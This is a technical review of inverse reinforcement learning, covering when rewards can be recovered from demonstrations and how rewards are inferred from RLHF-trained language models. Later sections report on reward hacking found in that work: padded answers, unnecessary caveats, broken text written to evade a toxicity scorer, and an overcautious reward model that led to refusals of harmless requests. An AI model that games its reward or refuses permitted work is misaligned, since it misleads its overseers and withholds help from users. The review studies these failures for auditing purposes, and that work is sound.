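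An explanation based on importance ratios doesn't fit SAC very well. SAC learns the value of the stored action and then draws the next action from the current policy, so its standard form needs no importance ratio. PPO does use one, because it makes several passes over each batch of data (Gleave and colleagues used four) and the policy changes between passes. Clipping the ratio limits the effect, but PPO would still be at least as suspect as SAC if importance ratios were the problem.

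The derivation also uses a formula for the variance of a product that requires the two factors to be independent, but here the factors, the ratio and the size of the update, both depend on the same state and action. Even without this problem, greater variance would mainly mean that rewards learned with SAC differ more from run to run, so some of them should transfer well. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by learning several rewards with each optimizer and measuring how far they are from the known reward, but they report only the scores of new agents.

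An off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help separate the two explanations. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. TD3 failed at the imitation stage, with returns that varied widely across ten seeds in the maze. The paper attributes this to vanishing gradients that arise because a deterministic policy explores little, so its early behavior hardly overlaps with the expert's and the discriminator gives it almost no useful signal. The result is therefore not evidence about transfer. Varying the weight of SAC's entropy bonus would be a more direct test, since data reuse would stay the same.

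Neither paper considers a simpler possibility, that the SAC learner improves too quickly. SAC shortens the phase in which the reward network is trained on clumsy behavior, and Zhang's group shortened it further by updating the SAC policy several times for each discriminator update. In McKinney and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment, a better original agent also came with a worse reward for new agents.

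This would explain, without appealing to entropy or importance ratios, why SAC produces better imitators but worse rewards. It also predicts that a new agent trained on SAC's reward should do badly even in the original environment, which is easy to check. If so, periodically replacing the SAC learner with an untrained one, as in IRL++, should improve both retraining and transfer.

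## When the true reward can be recovered

The conditions for recovering the true reward are known exactly. Demonstrations from one environment determine a state-only reward if the environment's actions differ in the right way. If the reward also depends on the action, one environment isn't enough without further information about the reward or the expert. Zhang and colleagues believe that almost every large environment allows AIRL to recover the known reward, so they attribute AIRL's poor transfer to the optimizer, but their argument for this belief fails.

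### The condition for a state-only reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that we know the expert's action probabilities exactly, as we would after unlimited demonstrations. They prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the expert's policy and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

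where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. The free choice of v is the ambiguity from potential shaping. With 16 states and four actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers. The action probabilities provide only 48, three per state, because they have to sum to 1. That leaves 16 free numbers, one for each state.

A state-only reward removes most of this freedom. Suppose two state-only rewards r and r′ produce the same policy, and let f be the difference between their value functions. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

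r′(s) − r(s) = f(s) − γ E[f(s′)].

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of f in the next state must be the same for every action. Conversely, any f with this property produces a rival reward that explains the expert equally well. This rival differs from the true reward by a constant exactly when f is constant, because the difference between the rewards is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of f in the state where f is largest, and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum of f in the state where f is smallest.

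One environment determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of state whose expected value at the next state does not depend on the action in any state. This can be checked with the matrices T_a, which hold the transition probabilities of each action a. The matrix of a reference action is subtracted from each of the others, and the resulting matrices are stacked. The condition holds if the stack has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The test uses differences between actions because the expert's choices show only how it compares actions.

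### When the links between states are not enough

If the environment is deterministic, decomposability (the condition in AIRL's theorems that links all the states together) is exactly what we need to recover the true reward. It isn't enough when outcomes are random.

One example has three rooms, L, M and H, and two actions. From any room, "safe" leads to M, and "gamble" leads to L or H with equal probability. Every room can lead to all three, so the environment is decomposable. If the known reward is 1 in H and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the expert gambles 61 percent of the time. An expert with a reward of 1 in L and 0 elsewhere would do the same, because a gamble is as likely to end in L as in H. Here f is 1 in L, 0 in M and −1 in H, and its expected value is 0 after either action.

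The demonstrations show how M compares with the average of L and H, but not whether L or H is better. If a new layout lets the agent choose between L and H, an agent trained on the rival reward goes to L and gets nothing.

A third action that leads to L a quarter of the time and to H otherwise would solve the problem, because the expert would choose it more often than the even gamble if H is better. Cao and colleagues prove that decomposability is enough if the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities in each state equals the number of possible next states. This condition is stricter than necessary, since changing the odds of the gamble to 60:40 in just one of the three rooms would also rule out the rival.

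Their own counterexample is even simpler. It has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other, but the agent never makes a choice that could reveal its reward.

### Does the rank condition work?

Zhang and colleagues replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the expert chooses the actions. They conclude that AIRL can recover a state-only reward if and only if

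rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix. Their starting point is correct. If b is the error in the recovered reward, then b(s) = γ E[f(s′)] − f(s) must hold for every action. They then average this equation over the expert's actions, which gives b = (γP − I)f, set the left side to zero and count the solutions.

Averaging over actions discards the information that identifies the reward. Before averaging, f had to satisfy one equation per action in each state, with the same b in all of that state's equations. After averaging, each state has only one equation, which any f satisfies for a suitable b. Setting b to zero then assumes the conclusion, because b is the error that the proof is supposed to rule out.

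The discount factor causes another problem. No eigenvalue of P has magnitude greater than 1, so for γ below 1 the matrix γP − I is invertible and has rank |S|, not |S| − 1. The proof lets γ approach 1 to avoid this, but the rank drops only at γ = 1, so the limit doesn't cover an expert with γ = 0.99.

The three-room example shows that the condition isn't sufficient. Every row of P is about (0.305, 0.39, 0.305), so P − I has rank 2 and meets the condition, but whether the reward is in L or H still can't be determined from the demonstrations.

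The condition isn't necessary either, as a three-state example from *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows. The agent never leaves either outer state, and from the middle state it moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3. P − I has rank 1, and the paper concludes that AIRL can't recover the reward. But suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state, and the expert chooses them equally often. Its choices then imply that all three states have the same value, which is possible only if they have the same reward. This determines the reward up to a constant. If the environment instead picks the next state at random regardless of the expert's action, the demonstrations provide no information about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can determine whether the reward is recoverable.

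Zhang and colleagues support their condition with random matrix theory. They can't observe P for a real environment, so they treat it as random, with all rows of probabilities equally likely. One singular value of P − I is exactly 0, and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows, which gives the required rank. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result, and they extend it to environments with a few obstacles.

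This may be true of such matrices, but it doesn't help, because the result applies equally to environments with a single action. They also differ from the matrices of a maze, where the agent can only move to nearby positions. For a walker that steps left or right at random on a ring of 900 positions, the smallest nonzero singular value is about 0.00002, far from 1.

The argument fails, though a repaired version would support a narrower conclusion. If we draw a separate random transition matrix for each action, the difference between any two of them almost always has rank |S| − 1, so two actions are enough to recover the reward. Most environments whose actions have unrelated, scattered effects therefore allow recovery. Actions in mazes and robot tasks don't have such effects, but PointMaze may still allow recovery because its movement is close to deterministic and the agent can stay almost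 still. The optimizer may still be the cause of AIRL's poor transfer, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Control costs

Most of the robot rewards include control penalties, which a state-only model can't represent, and one environment isn't enough to determine a state-action reward. A state-only model can fit the expert perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose entering room A is worth 0.4 more than entering room B, but to reach A the agent has to push a door, which carries a penalty of 0.5. The expert then prefers B by 0.1. A state-only reward can't include the penalty for pushing, so it has to give B the higher reward to match the expert. If a new layout removes the door, an agent trained on this reward still chooses B and gets 0.4 less true reward than it would from A.

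In larger environments, a state-only reward usually can't fit such an expert at all. If the expert can reach A with either a strong or a weak push, it prefers the weak one, whereas a state-only reward predicts that it uses both equally often. Cao and colleagues give an exact test. Some state-only reward explains the expert only if a single function v satisfies

α [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ (E[v(s′)|s, a] − E[v(s′)|s, b])

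for every state and every pair of actions a and b. If no v does, they suggest using the one with the smallest squared error. The test requires the expert's action probabilities and the dynamics, but not the known reward, so it would also work with human demonstrators.

To avoid these problems, experimenters could remove the control cost before training the expert, or give the algorithm the cost formula and have it learn only the rest of the reward. Any two candidate rewards would then differ by a function of the state, and the condition for state-only rewards would apply again.

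### Deadlines and discount factors

The result that one environment can't determine a state-action reward assumes an expert that acts the same way at all times, but an expert with a deadline acts differently depending on how many steps are left. At its last step, it has no future rewards to consider, so its choices show how the immediate rewards for different actions compare within each state. Its choices at earlier steps also show how the states compare with each other.

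Kim and others used this in 2021 to show when demonstrations determine the reward in deterministic environments with a fixed horizon. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random outcomes and to any known terminal reward. For example, in a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on the action. In an environment where state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, seven steps are enough.

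No horizon is long enough for the corridor with two rooms, where raising the rooms' reward and lowering the corridor's still cancels out.

The reward must also stay the same over time, and the expert must know how much time is left. The standard robot observations contain no clock, so an expert trained on them can't base its actions on the time left, even if its episodes always last 1,000 steps.

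Two experts with different discount factors can also determine a state-action reward. A rival must differ from the known reward by shaping for both experts, so there must be functions f₁ and f₂ with

f₁(s) − γ₁ E[f₁(s′)] = f₂(s) − γ₂ E[f₂(s′)].

This rearranges to f₁(s) − f₂(s) = E[γ₁f₁(s′) − γ₂f₂(s′)]. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so γ₁f₁ − γ₂f₂ has the same expected value under every action. If the environment meets the condition for state-only rewards, that function is a constant c. Then f₁ − f₂ also equals c, and both equations can hold only if f₁ and f₂ are constants.

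*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two conditions are equivalent and recovers an action-dependent reward this way on a grid with 100 squares. When a benchmark's experts are trained agents, adding a second discount factor requires only one more training run.

### Experts in several environments

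A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can also rule out other rewards that explain the first expert. In the two-door example, suppose another expert acts in the layout with the doors swapped, and both experts have an entropy bonus. The reward of −9 for going left explains the first expert but wrongly predicts that the second prefers to go right, into room B. With both experts, only the reward in the starting room X remains undetermined, because the agent leaves X after one step whatever it does. This ambiguity matters only in a layout where the agent can stay in X or come back to it.

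Rolland and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test. Two experts determine a state-action reward up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from both sets of transition probabilities has rank 2|S| − 1. All 100 of their trials with 18 states, five actions and random dynamics passed. Two versions of the 100-square grid, which differed in how often the agent's moves went wrong, also passed.

Some rewards can't be recovered from any number of experts. For example, if the weather affects the agent but the agent can't affect the weather, no behavior can reveal a bonus for sunny days. Not knowing the bonus is harmless as long as the agent can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derive a weaker condition, under which every reward that fits the observed experts produces the right policy in one particular new environment. In a windy grid with 400 states, four experts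 with different wind patterns were enough to plan for any other pattern, although the reward was still not unique.

Knowing the form of the reward also helps. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, again with 400 states. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, with unknown weights, let them determine it exactly from two experts. Two experts weren't enough without that assumption. Robot rewards are similar sums of speed, survival and control cost. Giving an algorithm these terms would probably make recovery much easier, but the algorithm would then already have most of the answer.

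All these results assume perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this matters using an example with two states, 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 in state 1. In one environment, the actions have no effect. In the other, one action in state 0 raises the probability of staying there by β. Any β above zero passes the rank test, but if β is small, the opposite reward, −1 in state 1, fits both experts almost as well as the true reward.

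With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the expert chooses the better action in state 0 about 50.2 percent of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would choose the same action 49.8 percent of the time. Telling the two experts apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 50,000 recorded decisions in that state. In an environment where the actions have large effects, an agent trained on the wrong reward would avoid the state it should seek.

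Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different the environments are. In each environment, the shaping terms that can't be inferred from the expert's behavior form a linear subspace. The *principal angles* between two environments' subspaces measure how much they overlap. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the relevant angle is the smallest one after excluding the constants. If it is close to zero, some wrong reward will fit both experts almost perfectly.

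One paper proves that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments are different enough and the reward fits both experts closely enough. A reward learned from one expert transfers only to small changes in that expert's environment. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs on the order of K²/ε² steps to find a reward under which K experts are within ε of optimal, and tests it on a small grid.

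The number of demonstrations matters less than the choice of environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But this measure excludes reward errors that don't affect the expert's behavior, and more data from the same environment can't reduce them.

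### Choosing where to watch the expert

When environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed *environment design* for this in 2024. Their method searches for dynamics under which the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst, then collects an expert demonstration under those dynamics. The resulting rewards transferred better than those learned from randomly chosen environments, but the method came without guarantees.

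Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published a method with guarantees in November. It works in two phases:

1. Watch the expert in each available environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. From then on, choose the environment that would add the most information about parts of the reward that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. Update the estimate after each demonstration.

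The loss in the worst available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate of improvement in the second phase doesn't depend on how many environments are available. An environment outside the set has an additional error that no amount of data removes if that environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal.

In one experiment, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states and five actions. Where a method could choose, it had ten environments available. These either all differed from each other to a similar degree or included some that were much more unusual than others. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

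| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavior cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

IRL did worse than behavior cloning when trained in a single environment, even though transfer is the main reason to learn a reward. The recovered reward could depend on the action, so the theory predicts that it would transfer poorly. Using several environments brought most of the improvement when they differed to a similar degree. Actively choosing environments mattered more when they differed unevenly.

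Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 small mazes with 49 states each. Without the first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with both phases, which has the guarantee, caught up only after about 60. The algorithm often selected mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert with an entropy bonus moves at random there, which shows that all the places it can reach have the same reward.

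Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the size of the entropy bonus is known. They haven't tested their method with neural networks. The experiments by Rolland and colleagues and by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also use environments small enough to list every state, so none of these studies shows that using several environments would fix the rewards AIRL learns on simulated robots. Testing this would be fairly easy, since one could train experts on the same known reward in several versions of Ant with different leg lengths.

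### Assumptions in place of more environments

When a second environment isn't available, an algorithm can use an assumption about the true reward to choose among the candidate rewards, but the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change during an episode. These are harder to recover because every time step adds its own free parameters. They prove that their algorithm finds a reward that explains the expert's behavior with the fewest possible changes, and that it does so in polynomial time. The algorithm starts at the end of the episode and extends an interval backward for as long as a single reward can explain the behavior, then starts a new interval. They also give an approximate method for finding a reward that combines as few features as possible.

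They tested both ideas on small grids. If the true reward never changes, their problem becomes the fixed-horizon problem that Kim and others studied, and the same conditions determine whether the answer is unique. Otherwise, several rewards may tie for the fewest changes, and the algorithm returns only one of them.

Multi-task IRL combines demonstrations from many agents in the same environment, each with its own reward, such as a city's commuters, who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. This helps with coverage. For example, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan et al., 2026) assumes that all the agents' policies are built from a few shared patterns, so its method can infer how one commuter would act at a station from the behavior of others who go there. The ambiguity from shaping remains, because every additional agent has its own unknown value function.

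Their October paper uses neural networks to represent the shared patterns when the states are continuous. It gives guarantees for limited data and reports lower losses in new environments than its baselines. The measured saving is in computing time, not in the number of demonstrations. With 128 agents, the method ran up to 13 times faster than one that handles each agent separately, because the slow calculations grow with the number of patterns instead of the number of agents.

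To get a unique reward, Tran and colleagues assume that in every state, the reward's average over actions, weighted by a known reference policy, is a known number. If the true reward violates this assumption, the method can return an entangled reward even with perfect data. In the two-door example, suppose we weight both actions equally and assume an average of zero. The true reward of 1 per step in G violates this assumption. The only reward that fits both the assumption and the expert is 4.5 for going right from X, −4.5 for going left and 0 in both rooms. This reward leads the agent into room B when the doors are swapped.

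## Language models trained on a known reward

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a second network called a *reward model* scores the response, and PPO or a similar algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) emphasize in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that this reward usually has to be built from human data, whereas a robot benchmark comes with a formula for the reward.

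A reward model can serve as the known reward. The language model trained on it is then the expert, and that language model's responses are the demonstrations. Even if the reward model is a poor measure of what people want, an accurate recovered reward should reproduce its flaws.

### Prompts, responses and the base model

Most of these studies treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. Because there are no later states, and so no later values, shaping leaves the reward ambiguous only up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

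One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The dynamics are then deterministic, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same text. But every text has only one predecessor, so texts with different beginnings are never linked and the environment isn't decomposable. The expert's choices reveal how the total reward of one response compares with that of another response to the same prompt, but not how each total is divided among the tokens. This comparison is enough if the known reward is given only for complete responses.

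The other big change is that the experimenters still have the *base model*, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training usually penalizes departures from it by maximizing

E[R(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π₀ the base model and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective is

π_E(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

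where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = β log(π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

If training raises the probability of a polite response from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of a rude one from 0.3 to 0.1, the log-ratios are 1.10 and −1.10. At β = 0.1, the known reward of the polite response must then be 0.22 higher than that of the rude one.

Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can calculate this log-ratio without an IRL algorithm. The formula gives a reward for any two models, however they were trained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses it to compare two unrelated base models, Gemma and Llama, by treating one as a fine-tuned version of the other. But the log-ratio equals the known reward only if the expert was trained with this penalty and came close to the optimum.

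### A toxicity classifier as the known reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) starts with a toy task in which a model with 70 million parameters completes short sentences with an adjective. The known reward was about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 adjectives were toxic. Afterwards none were, and the number of different non-toxic adjectives the model used fell from 50 to 31.

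They used a *maximum-margin* method to infer a reward from this contrast. The method looks for a reward that places the expert's responses as far above the base model's as possible. The reward is a linear function of the base model's internal representation of the text. If x is the expert's reward minus the base model's for a pair of responses, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so ranking a pair the wrong way round counts double. The recovered reward classified adjectives with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its rank correlation with the known reward was only 0.40, but the known reward has two main levels, which limits how high the correlation can go.

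The main experiment used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained with PPO against a toxicity classifier. The recovered rewards agreed with human labels on 84.15 percent of comments for the smaller model and 88.52 percent for the larger.

These figures are weak evidence about whether the known reward was recovered. According to the paper's training details, the reward network learned from 1,500 online comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic (described as "perfect demonstrations"), rather than from the trained models' responses. This is close to training a new toxicity classifier. Both recovered rewards also matched the human labels better than the known reward did, whereas a copy of the known reward should match them only equally well.

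Agreement with the known reward itself was lower. The larger model's reward agreed with it on 72.0 percent of the test comments, while a failed reward that classified every comment as non-toxic agreed on 64.2 percent. The paper's error analysis also doesn't match its main results. It reports that the smaller model's reward correctly classified 50 percent of toxic comments and 99.2 percent of non-toxic ones, which averages to 74.6 percent on a balanced test set.

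Joselowitz and colleagues also show that different recovered rewards can fit equally well. Training for 60 epochs produced 60 versions of the smaller model's reward. Eight of them classified comments about equally well, but some gave toxic comments large penalties and others gave harmless comments large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues attribute this to the variety in human preferences, which seems too generous, since all eight versions come from one training run on the same data. Much of the difference is probably in offset and scale, which the loss barely constrains. The offset is harmless here, but the scale is not entirely harmless because β works like the weight of an entropy bonus.

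For the retraining test, they trained the base models again with PPO on the recovered rewards. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, a separate collection of prompts, over 15 seeds:

| | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Trained on a reward from a failed expert | 16.5% | 23.6% |

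The result is clearer for the smaller model, because training the larger one on the known reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, which left little for a recovered reward to reproduce. In the last row, reinforcement learning had hardly changed the expert, so its behavior contained almost no information about the reward.

### Picking out the expert's response

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) infers the reward using only responses from the expert and the base model. Its algorithm, contrastive IRL, shows a network five responses to the same prompt, one from the expert and four from the base model. The network scores each response and learns to pick out the expert's.

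To see why the scores become rewards, consider the probability that response i is the expert's:

1. Before reading the responses, each of the five is equally likely to be the expert's.
2. If response i is the expert's, the probability of the whole set is π_E(yᵢ|x) times the product of π₀(yⱼ|x) over the other four.
3. Substituting the formula for π_E turns this into exp(R(x, yᵢ)/β) times the product of π₀ over all five responses, divided by Z(x).
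4. Everything except the exponential is the same for every i, so it cancels.

What remains is

P(i) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)/β) / Σ exp(R(x, yⱼ)/β).

A network that estimates this probability correctly must output R/β plus some function of the prompt. This output equals the log-ratio between expert and base model, up to a constant per prompt. In the example with one polite and one rude response, the odds are 3 to 1/3, so the polite response is the expert's with probability 0.9. There is no need to compute Z(x), which would require a sum over all possible responses.

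The base model stays fixed, unlike the learner in GAIL, and the expert's training penalized departures from this same model. Contrastive IRL therefore doesn't need adversarial training.

### How well IR³ recovers the reward

Beigi and colleagues used five existing reward models as known rewards and Llama-2-7B as the base model. The rank correlation between recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the ordinary correlation from 0.86 to 0.91. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum correlation for all five, but only one has a rank correlation that high. The recovered and known rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way 84 to 88 percent of the time.

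The paper doesn't specify whether the correlations compare responses to the same prompt or pool all prompts. Pooling could lower the correlations because the constant for each prompt is arbitrary. It could also raise them if both rewards tend to be higher for the same prompts. The pairwise figure is easier to interpret if both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

Increasing the number of contrastive pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. Doubling the data to 100,000 pairs, or doubling the size of the reward network, had no further effect.

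Next they trained the base model from scratch on the recovered reward with PPO and compared it with two methods that have no separate reward network. Imitation learning trains the base model to reproduce the expert's responses, much like behavior cloning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model's probabilities so that it favors the expert's responses over the base model's. The normalized score uses the base model in place of a random policy:

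| | Known-reward score | Normalized | Divergence from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.15 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Imitation learning | 3.78 | 0.68 | 0.044 |
| Contrastive IRL | 4.41 | 0.94 | 0.024 |
| DPO | 4.52 | 0.99 | 0.018 |
| Expert | 4.55 | 1 | 0 |

This is a proper retraining test, and the recovered reward passes it, unlike AIRL's reward in PointMaze. GPT-4 judged the retrained model's responses better than the expert's in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, depending on the reward model. The base model starts close to the expert and retraining removes only about half of the distance, so the divergence in the last column is less impressive than it looks.

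DPO scores slightly higher without an explicit reward, but Beigi and colleagues want a separate reward network because they can take it apart.

### Finding reward hacking in the recovered reward

*Reward hacking* is behavior that earns a high score from the reward model without being good, such as padding an answer because the reward model favors length. To look for it, Beigi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the last layer of the reward network is linear, each feature adds a specific amount to the reward. They flagged a feature if its contribution on known examples of hacking was at least two standard deviations above its normal average.

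For a reward model with a length bias, this flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious reward model, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging phrases. The combined contribution of the flagged features separated hacked from normal responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a hacked response gets a higher value than a normal one. The reward model's own score and simple rules such as length reached 0.58 to 0.79.

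Subtracting the flagged features from the reward and continuing to train reduced the hacking. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. In a synthetic test with a separate measure of true quality, the amount by which the proxy reward exceeded true quality fell from 1.86 to 0.41.

So the recovered reward contained information about what had gone wrong in training. But Beigi and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 labeled examples of each kind of reward hacking to choose the features, so the method explains hacking that someone has already noticed. They also didn't check whether the original reward models respond to the same features.

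### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use *Bayesian IRL*, which returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They pair one expert response with one base-model response and model the probability of preferring the expert's as

σ(α [R(y_E) − R(y₀)]),

where σ is the logistic function and α a fixed scale. With α = 1 this is the contrastive formula with two candidates. R is linear in fixed text features, and the algorithm learns a mean and a variance for each weight. It processes the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution that the previous round produced.

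When the known reward was a toxicity classifier, the recovered reward ranked the expert's response above the base model's in 75 percent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77 percent for one with 8 billion. When the known reward was a helpfulness reward model, the figure was 73 percent for both. These percentages don't measure agreement with the known reward, which would itself score below 100 percent because the base model sometimes writes the better response.

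In the retraining test, the reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and lowered toxicity about as much as training on the known reward did.

Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distribution narrowing over the rounds. But a distribution can narrow without becoming more accurate, and PPO used only its mean. The improvement must therefore have come from a better mean, probably because later rounds were based on more data.

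### Better classification, worse recovery

Many pairs give the algorithm little information because neither response is toxic. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It identifies these pairs from the reward's own margins or with the help of toxicity labels.

They measured the distance to the known reward with STARC, which ignores offset and scale like EPIC but runs from 0 to 2. F1 measures how well the reward classifies text as toxic or not:

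| | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from margins | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The reward that classifies best is the furthest from the known reward. The paper's text reports its distance as the smallest, but the paper's table contradicts this. If both rewards were normally distributed, distances of 0.63 and 0.82 would correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.66. Classification accuracy is a weak measure of recovery because recovering a score is harder than recovering the line between toxic and non-toxic.

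Retraining on the failure-aware reward lowered toxicity to about 6 percent, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the known reward.

### Prompts far from training

All four papers include a retraining test. Beigi and colleagues and Patel and colleagues also compare directly with the known reward's scores, and Joselowitz and colleagues compare classifications. None of the methods trains a policy alongside the reward, so the ordinary imitation test doesn't apply, though IR³'s baselines play a similar role.

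Nobody ran a strict transfer test, which would change the dynamics, because the dynamics of appending a token are fixed. The closest equivalent would be to use the recovered reward on a new task or on prompts unlike those in training. Joselowitz and colleagues scored their retrained models on prompts from a different source, and Patel and colleagues learned their rewards from model responses and tested them on human-written comments, but the task in both cases was still toxicity. Beigi and colleagues checked that retrained models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, which shows that retraining did no damage there but doesn't establish that the reward is right for those subjects.

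Bou and colleagues report that their reward's uncertainty rises with distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). This nearly follows from using a linear reward, because the reward's variance is a weighted sum of squared features and the distance is calculated from the same features. They don't report whether the reward's actual error also rises with distance.

That error would be easy to measure because a reward model can score any text. An experimenter could take prompts from an unrelated subject, generate several responses to each, and compare the two rewards prompt by prompt.

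A mismatch between the recovered and known rewards would be harder to interpret than in a robot benchmark. The formula for π_E holds only where reinforcement learning has optimized the model. On prompts outside its training, the expert's behavior depends on how the network happened to generalize. A perfect IRL algorithm would then recover a reward that explains this behavior but differs from the known one. The recovered reward may be more useful to someone auditing the model, but there is no ground truth to check it against.

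Some evidence suggests that log-ratios are fragile on unfamiliar wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. The log-ratio ranked all the original pairs correctly but only about 2 percent of the paraphrased pairs. A reward model with its own output layer, trained on the same data, got 100 percent. Razin and colleagues explain that raising the probability of particular tokens can lower the probability of other tokens with the same meaning. On new subjects, however, the log-ratio did as well as the separate reward model or better.

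Their models were trained on preference pairs rather than by reinforcement learning on a known reward, so the result may not hold exactly for models trained that way. The result is still a reason to prefer a separate reward network like IR³'s to the raw log-ratio, and to include paraphrases when comparing the recovered reward with the known one.

The problem of changing dynamics also arises for language models that act over many steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) fits a maximum-entropy model to an agent's moves in an environment with deterministic transitions. It scores each action by the inferred value of the state it leads to. This value may be entangled with the current dynamics, like the advantage in the two-door example. Researchers could check this with an agent trained on a known reward.
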